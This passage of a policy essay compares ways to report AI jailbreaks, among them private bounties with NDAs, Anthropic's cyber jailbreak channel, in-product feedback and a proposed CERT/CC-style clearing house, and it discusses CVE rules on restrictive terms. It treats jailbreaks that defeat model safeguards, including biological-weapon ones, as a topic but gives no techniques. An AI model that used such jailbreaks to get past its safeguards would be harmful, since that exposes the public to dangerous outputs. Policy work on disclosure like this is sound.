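| Private bounty | People the supplier accepts, who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Up to $50,000 at OpenAI | The finder stays silent unless the supplier consents |
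| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | None | The finder can tell other suppliers, and can publish once the timing is agreed |
| In-product feedback at Google | Any user | None | No acknowledgement |
| Proposed clearing house | Anyone who passes an identity check | A bounty that suppliers fund | All affected suppliers and relevant government bodies hear at once, and the finder can publish after an embargo |

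Private bounties let suppliers test safeguards before release. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round that offered up to $25,000. A supplier that selects its participants also avoids most of the junk reports that overwhelmed curl.

A working jailbreak for biological weapons should not be on social media, but the NDAs forbid more than publishing working jailbreaks. AI Frontiers quotes Anthropic's ban on disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether a participant may warn another supplier whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's public bounty for ordinary flaws leaves researchers free to report similar ones to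 other companies, so they have more freedom to warn others about ordinary flaws than about the most dangerous jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected suppliers. This seems clearly better than the present terms, because it would keep the dangerous details secret without hiding how often safeguards fail. They also ask for bounties that run all year. OpenAI had already made its biological programme permanent in July, though it is still private.

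An NDA may also put off some of the people a supplier most wants. AI Frontiers describes critical comments on the website Hacker News about an earlier round of OpenAI's biological bounty, including one from someone who works in the area and thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". These comments are weak evidence, because people who were happy to sign had little reason to write.

Anthropic's cyber channel has better terms. It opened in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, and covers jailbreaks that affect that model's cyber safeguards. Finders don't have to sign an NDA and may report the same jailbreak to other suppliers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, and the timing supports their explanation. Leaked details of a cyber jailbreak may also do less harm than those of a biological one, which would justify some difference in the rules, but not keeping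 resolved biological jailbreaks secret indefinitely.

A clearing house would be an independent organisation that received jailbreaks, rated them, warned every affected supplier and arranged publication. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated software reports since 1988. FLARE-AI can already send AI reports to CERT/CC. One submission could reach all five suppliers whose models share a weakness. The clearing house would also keep a dated record of each report, even if a supplier ignored it, which would weaken any legal motive for silence.

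Such an organisation would have its own problems. A store of working jailbreaks for many models would attract thieves, so the organisation might need to keep the most dangerous details elsewhere. It would depend on money from the companies it was meant to hold to account. Identity checks would exclude people who will only report anonymously. And it couldn't make a supplier fix anything, although it might embarrass some into trying by publishing figures on how long fixes take. For now, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share information about jailbreaks under an existing agreement. AI Frontiers asks for figures on how much they use it.

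### When terms of use get in the way of an identifier

The CVE Program has already dealt with a smaller version of the NDA problem. Its rule 3.2.4.2 requires CNAs to offer a way to request an identifier without accepting restrictive terms. If a CNA doesn't, the finder may go to another CNA. A finder that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may instead assign the identifier directly.

OpenAI is a CNA, so this rule applies to it. If a jailbreak qualified as a vulnerability and the private biological bounty were the only place to report it, the NDA would conflict with the rule. OpenAI can easily comply by keeping a separate address for CVE requests, with no NDA required.

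The rule won't help with most jailbreaks, because most don't qualify for an identifier. It doesn't require a supplier to pay or offer a safe harbour. It also doesn't release a finder from an NDA they have already signed, so anyone who thinks a jailbreak deserves an identifier should ask for one before joining a private bounty.
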